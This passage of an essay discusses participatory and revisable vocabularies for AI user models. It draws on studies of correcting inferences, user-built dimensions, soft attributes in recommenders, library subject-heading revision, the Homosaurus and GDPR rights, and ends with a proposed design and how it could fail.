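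The strongest protection is a right for users to add a dimension without majority consent, for example when 50 of them sign a request. Each extra weight adds noise, but developers can avoid most of it by setting the weight to zero for anyone who hasn't asked for the dimension, which leaves predictions about those users unchanged.

This works for user models because each person can have a different one. A constitution for a shared model is harder because each principle affects everyone's answers. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays on record. The public's constitution could have included the two statements about the common good and individual liberty, with both marked as contested. The model would still need a way to act when they conflict, but its developers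 would know that the question was open.

### Objections to participation

Critics have warned for years that participation can be superficial. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues argue that companies can co-opt participation, and that including people's data is not the same as letting them take part.

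*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three American public projects. In one, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported six community meetings about the project, but the stakeholders named in its evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists affected families as participants. Families objected to one of the dimensions, arguing that the tool treats poverty as a sign of risk. The county's process didn't provide for such an objection, and the official documents don't record it as something to consider.

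These failures are a reason to give participants binding powers. In Oakland, California, the city council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before approving new surveillance technology. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena chose their cases to illustrate a theory, so their study can't show how often participation fails, but it does show that the number of meetings held is poor evidence of success.

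Participation is also work. Tawana Petty, who spent years organizing against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Paying people helps, but practice varies. Community Alignment paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour, while the people who checked answers about their own communities for *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) were unpaid. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that many projects depend on training, facilitation and translation as well as sustained pay.

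Paying participants doesn't remove the extra burden on small groups. Ten projects that each want 50 participants need up to half of a community of 1,000, but at most one in 2,000 people from a population of a million. Developers could reduce this burden by sharing what earlier participants said, if those participants agree. Many users would probably accept some effort, since people in the PRISM-X study preferred methods that let them state their own preferences.

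A group's spokesperson may not represent what most members want. A religious leader, for example, might ask for a stricter dimension than most observant users want. Developers can check a spokesperson's proposal with a random sample of the group and make the dimension optional for each member. Majorities have unrepresentative spokespeople too, but someone else involved in the decision is more likely to speak up for their members and disagree with them.

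Ordinary users may also lack expertise. *Knowing Is Not Telling*, which tested what language models know about communities that live on both sides of a border, first accepted annotators who had either community membership or training in ethnology. The researchers later required both, because membership alone did not reliably mean that annotators knew the cross-border facts being tested. This is a good reason not to treat any member as an authority on a community's history, but a much weaker reason not to ask Marta what matters to her.

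Finally, the company usually still makes the decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of its "public feedback mechanisms", which means that participants are consulted but don't decide. OpenAI can reasonably defend this, because participants judged single answers, which can't show whether a rule would allow manipulation on a massive scale, and somebody has to consider that. But this defense only justifies a power to refuse harmful changes, not a power to ignore any change.

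A company could promise in advance to add every dimension that meets a published threshold, unless it gives a public reason based on harm or feasibility. Participatory design began in Scandinavia with unionized workers, so employers couldn't easily break their agreements. AI users have no comparable organization, so for now such a promise would depend on the company's goodwill or on a law like Oakland's.

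## Vocabularies that users can revise

A list of dimensions that users helped to write can still fail people who join later, or people whose lives have changed. Revisability is the possibility of changing the list after it is in use. Marta might want to revise any of these:

- A score: she lowers "respect for tradition" from 0.8 to 0.3.
- A dimension: she adds "family duty", which the list lacks.
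- A rule: she asks for a change in how the list itself changes, such as who may propose a dimension or retire one.

Most controls let users change only their scores. Grundy's user, for example, could get a score corrected but couldn't add a word to the system's vocabulary. Free-text notes go further because a user can write in anything she likes, but the company still decides which subjects the notes may cover.

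### Correcting inferences in plain language

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a system that tells people what it has inferred from their choices and lets them object. The paper starts from the problem that any two options differ in many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but a statistical model could just as easily attribute the choice to Brown coming first alphabetically.

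Their method finds a short list of plausible reasons in four steps:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of options and gives five reasons for choosing each side, or about 1,000 reasons in all.
2. The model merges these into about 50 recurring themes and condenses the themes into named dimensions. The researchers used ten dimensions each for moral dilemmas and movies, and 15 each for wines and for answers from AI models.
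3. The model compares options in pairs on each dimension, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns its verdicts into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction in a text embedding that best matches those scores, so the system can rate new options too.

The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas include moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and tradition adherence. None is about family, so Marta's sense of duty would probably be split between social harmony and tradition adherence.

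In two preregistered experiments, 450 people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 people made 20 choices each between movies. One group in each experiment only made choices. The other two groups also saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could move it to any of five levels.

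The system then looks for the coefficients c that make this total as small as possible:

(misfit to the choices) + (λ/2)|c|² + (μ/2)|c − m|²

Here m is the average of the values implied by the person's corrections, λ pulls all the coefficients toward zero, and μ sets how much weight the corrections get relative to the choices. Suppose the system tells Marta "You value tradition" after each of four choices, with a value of 1 each time, and she removes the inference once. Removal sets that value to zero, so her average for tradition is 0.75 before a final rescaling. Someone who dislikes tradition can't express that by removing inferences, but with five levels they could change "value" to "downplay", which has a negative value.

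Even without corrections, the named dimensions predicted left-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most, so using dimensions that people can read did not reduce accuracy here.

The corrections added less. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the same dimensions and the choices alone:

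| What people could do | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Movies, tuned | Movies, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

"Live" means the values of λ and μ that the researchers set before the experiment. "Tuned" means values they picked afterward by testing on other participants. Tuning this way is fair, but a company would need a pilot study to do it. With the live settings, only the 1.8-point gain is clearly more than chance. Corrections helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, which is when a new user would need them.

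People liked the corrected profiles more than these gains would justify. All four groups that made corrections preferred the summary that used them to the one that didn't, including the movie group, whose corrections did not improve accuracy. Marta may have good reasons to want a description she agrees with, but her approval is weak evidence that the system will now predict her choices better.

Participants could revise only their scores. The language model named the dimensions, and the researchers kept the ten along which the options in their collection varied most, which tends to exclude values that seldom come up. Wojtowicz and colleagues also published a prompt for an alternative method, not used in the experiments, in which the model must reject any dimension unless real people actively prefer each end of it. This rule would keep "formal or casual" but drop religious observance if observant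 users care about it and everyone else is indifferent.

A related system, described in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), turns the user's answers into new rules. A language model searches example tasks for dimensions it has no information on yet, asks the user about them, and writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." A rule can include a condition, so Daniel could have one about Saturday flights. In a study with 30 people, the system made better decisions than the alternatives and took less effort than continual feedback.

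But the system keeps a revised set of rules only if it does at least as well as the old set on recent decisions. This test prevents one misleading answer from replacing good rules. It would also hinder Daniel if he had only just begun to keep the Sabbath, because the new rule would fail on the Saturday flights he used to accept. Hyk and Saisubramanian say they assume users' preferences are stable. A user who has changed her mind needs a way to overrule the test.

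### When users build the dimensions

*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents Attrify, a system that works on collections of student essays and lets users start from their own words. A user types a quality that matters to them, such as "take a clear stance", and the system turns it into a short program that gives every essay a value. The user reads a description of the program and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes.

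Most such phrases are "soft", meaning they have several reasonable interpretations. To estimate softness, a language model writes ten ways of applying the phrase, and software scores how much they differ in meaning, from 0 to 100. If the score is 65 or above, Attrify only asks questions. Below 65, it also writes programs, and it keeps asking for clarification until the score falls to 30. The measure is reasonable, since its scores correlated at 0.74 with people's ratings of 50 phrases.

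Thirty-two people spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that could write the same kind of program, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Twelve would choose Attrify for a similar task and 16 would choose the chatbot, but 20 of these 28 preferred whichever they had used second.

Clarifying a phrase often didn't make it easier to compute. Softness rose after 46% of follow-up answers, about as often as it fell. One participant explained "strong reasoning" as empirical evidence, credible sources and a synthesis of findings, and its softness score rose from 39 to 62. Each detail was useful to a human reader but could be measured in several ways. Another participant complained of the system's "fundamental absence of taste".

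Participants accepted 88% of the programs that Attrify proposed and 91% of the chatbot's. When the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% of the programs gave more than half the essays a zero. Most of the programs (63%) only looked for words on a fixed list. A zero can be correct, since many essays may lack the quality being measured. Still, Holter and colleagues suspect that people relied too heavily on the AI's suggestions, and they acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the programs measured what users meant.

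Marta, for example, could add "family duty", approve a sensible description of it, and get a program that counts the words "parents" and "duty". The program would give zero to an answer that says "your mother is counting on you". The dimension would have the right name but would almost never affect her answers.

### Soft attributes in recommender systems

The term "soft attribute" comes from research on recommender systems. A camera's price is a hard attribute, because a catalog settles it. Whether a movie is funny is soft. Radlinski, Boutilier and colleagues, in *Subjective Attributes in Conversational Recommendation Systems*, argued against "shoehorning" people into predefined vocabularies and described three ways in which people can mean different things by a word:

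- Degree: two people agree on which cameras cost more but draw the line for "cheap" at different prices.
- Sense: one person means clever dialogue by "funny" and another means slapstick, so they would rank the same movies differently.
- Composition: a "safe" car means child restraints and a good crash rating to a young parent, and high-performance brakes to a sports-car enthusiast.

A user and a system can differ over a word in several ways, and each calls for its own kind of revision. Moving a threshold fixes a difference of degree. A user can explain a composite word by listing its parts, but a difference of sense usually takes examples. If Marta and the system mean different things by "tradition", no score will describe her well, and she would do better to mark a few answers that fit what she means by it.

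*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add subjective attributes to a recommender already trained on ratings alone. When some users have tagged movies as "violent", software looks for a direction in the recommender's embeddings that separates those movies from the rest. Adding a tag therefore requires no retraining, which weakens the excuse that new dimensions are too expensive.

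The method assumes, however, that the recommender will have learned a direction for any tag that matters to a "broad swath" of users, and it treats any tag without one as having little use. It could therefore dismiss a tag that matters a great deal to 2% of users because the recommender never learned their tastes. Radlinski and colleagues point to another bias in open vocabularies: even systems that invite free-form tags often steer people toward labels that others have already used.

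### How libraries revise their vocabularies

Librarians have long changed vocabularies while people were using them. The Library of Congress maintains subject headings, the standard terms that catalogers in many libraries attach to books. In 2014 students and librarians at Dartmouth College asked it to replace "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented immigrants", according to Literary Hub's *The Library of Congress will no longer use “aliens” and “illegal aliens”*.

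The Library of Congress investigated and agreed that the heading "Illegal aliens" was a problem. In a statement quoted in Small Town Immigration's *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"* (2016), it called the phrase pejorative and said that people often misunderstood "Aliens". It planned to use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead, but Congress blocked the change, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee Libraries. In November 2021, the Library replaced the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021) praised the decision, while an objector quoted in infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings* (2021) attributed it to "a progressive preference to control language".

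The petition worked, but it took seven years, and the petitioners didn't get the term they had asked for. They had the right to propose a revision but no control over the rules for deciding it. Libraries could also change their own catalogs, an option that users of an AI assistant usually lack. The University of Wisconsin libraries were planning to do so when the Library of Congress acted.

The Homosaurus is a community-run vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. It began in 1982 as a list of Dutch keywords at a gay and lesbian documentation center in Amsterdam. More than 150 institutions now use it, usually alongside the Library of Congress headings. *Building and sustaining the Homosaurus, an inclusive LGBTQ+ linked data vocabulary* (St-Amour, Adolpho and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision process in which anyone can suggest a term. A committee considers whether LGBTQ+ communities use the term,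 whether it is relevant, and whether other vocabularies already cover it well. The full committee has to approve the draft, and new terms come out about twice a year.

Homosaurus's record keeping would suit a user model well. Its *Metadata Application Profile* (2022) gives every concept a permanent number that stays the same even if the term changes or points to another one. The notes for the March 2026 release, Homosaurus (2026), list each change separately, often with the name of the person who suggested it. Under one change, catalogers should now use "Romani" only for people who identify that way themselves.

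Community control has not made the vocabulary complete. The early version covered white gay men best, until a major revision between 2013 and 2015 broadened it. Funding is also a problem. The US government withdrew a grant for the Spanish version in April 2025, though the team still finished its main work. A library term needs only a label and a note on how to use it, but a new dimension in a user model also needs a reliable way to score people and answers, which Attrify's programs had trouble providing.

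### What data protection law gives users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some power to revise what a company records about them. They can get a copy of their data, as the users in the study of ChatGPT's memories did. They can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. They can also object to profiling that a company justifies by its "legitimate interests", and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

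These rights extend to inferred attributes. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that personal data include opinions about a person, such as an examiner's comments on a written exam. Guidelines from EU data protection regulators apply the right of correction to a profile or score as well as to the facts behind it.

It can be difficult to prove that an inference is inaccurate. In the guidelines' example, a medical practice's computer puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The entry may be statistically correct even if he never falls ill. He may not be able to get it changed, but he can add a statement.

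The GDPR probably gives Marta no right to a new dimension. A company's list of dimensions is not data about her, so she has nothing to correct. She could argue that a profile without family duty is incomplete, at least for an assistant that advises people on moving away. But under the regulation, completeness depends on the purpose of the processing, which the company defines. Even if she could add a statement about family duty, the regulation doesn't clearly require the company to use it when the assistant answers her.

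A user might at least be able to find out which dimensions counted. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a woman refused a cell phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in the check. This right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it would help a bank's customer more than someone who got poor advice.

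In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let companies refuse people's requests for their data if the requests were for purposes other than protecting that data. This could hinder studies that depend on donated records, like the one on ChatGPT's memories. The proposal contained no new right to challenge a company's categories.

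### A design for a revisable vocabulary

A company could go well beyond the law. To let users revise scores, dimensions and rules, it would need at least five things.

Users need a free-text option that the system actually uses. For example, a user named Marta might write that she owes her parents more than most advice assumes, and the assistant would consider that sentence when it answers her. If the software only converts her sentence into existing scores, she is no better off than people who wrote in their own answers on the census, which clerks then coded as White.

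The company also needs to count what its dimensions miss. It could regularly ask a random sample of users what matters to them and whether their profile covers it. Suppose they write 10,000 statements, including 60 about duties to parents, and say that the profile misses 48 of those. The 48 are under 0.5% of all statements, so a cutoff of 1% would discard the subject even though the profile misses 80% of the statements about it. It would be better to hold a review whenever a subject has at least 50 statements and users report that the profile misses more than half of them.

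Each version of the list should have a date, a record of changes and permanent identifiers, as in the Homosaurus. Every stored score should include the version it came from. Otherwise, someone who sees Marta's score for tradition fall from 0.8 to 0.3 can't tell whether she changed or "family duty" became a separate dimension.

Users should be able to appeal both the company's decisions and the rules for revising the vocabulary. Marta can change her own scores without asking anyone, and a fixed number of signatures could be enough to add an optional dimension. If the company refuses, or if she thinks the required number is too high, people outside the product team should hear her appeal, answer by a deadline and publish their reasons.

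Finally, entries should expire. A score might lapse after a year unless the user confirms it or new evidence supports it. A dimension's expiry date should instead trigger a review in which the company has to justify keeping the dimension to the people it describes, or justify removing it to the people who rely on it. Automatically dropping dimensions that few people use would remove minority values first. The last remnant of the DSM's homosexuality diagnosis stayed in the manual for 40 years after the 1973 vote to remove the diagnosis, and a review date might have led to its removal sooner.

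### Where the design could fail

Frequent revision makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose the average score for tradition is 0.50 under the old list and 0.40 a year later under the new one. If developers scored a random sample of users both ways on the day of the change and got averages of 0.50 and 0.42, then 0.08 of the 0.10 drop comes from the new definition and 0.02 from other causes.

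This correction is never exact, and the errors build up. If each correction has a standard error of 0.01, the error after nine revisions is about 0.03, more than the 0.02 that the developers wanted to detect. Developers therefore have good reason to release changes twice a year instead of every week, and to change a common core of dimensions as little as possible. They can still accept optional dimensions, since adding one needn't change the definitions of the others.

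People may also abuse the system. How much this matters depends on who relies on the score. If Marta exaggerates her sense of duty to an assistant, she mostly affects the answers she gets. But a bank customer who could set his own score for "financial prudence" would have an obvious reason to choose the highest one. In such cases, users should be able to challenge the evidence and propose dimensions, but not set their own scores. An organized campaign could also flood the company with requests for a new dimension. Keeping such dimensions optional would limit the damage.

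Privacy is a harder problem because a sentence can reveal much more than a score. Someone who explains why she wants discretion may have to disclose her religion or an illness. The company can keep the free text separate from advertising data, let users delete it, and remove the copies used for counting once the count is done. It can also withhold counts for very small groups, which might identify someone. But if it withholds the count for every subject with fewer than 50 statements, the smallest minorities disappear from the published figures. The company could show those counts to outside reviewers in confidence.

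The language model may still interpret the free text using the old vocabulary. It might treat Marta's sentence about her parents as a general liking for tradition and recommend church weddings. Nobody would notice, because her profile would still show her own words. Asking her to approve the model's interpretation isn't enough, because people in the movie experiment preferred profiles that predicted no better, and Attrify's users accepted nearly all of its programs.

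A better check is to generate two answers to each of 20 questions, one with her statement and one without, and have her choose between them without knowing which is which. If the statement made no difference to how well the answers suited her, there would be only about a 2% chance that she picked the answer written with it in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. Few people would sit through 20 comparisons, but developers could pool shorter tests from many users. They should then compare the results by subject. If users prefer the answers that use their statements 75% of the time overall but only 50% of the time when the statements concern religion, the model is failing religious users even though they can write whatever they like.
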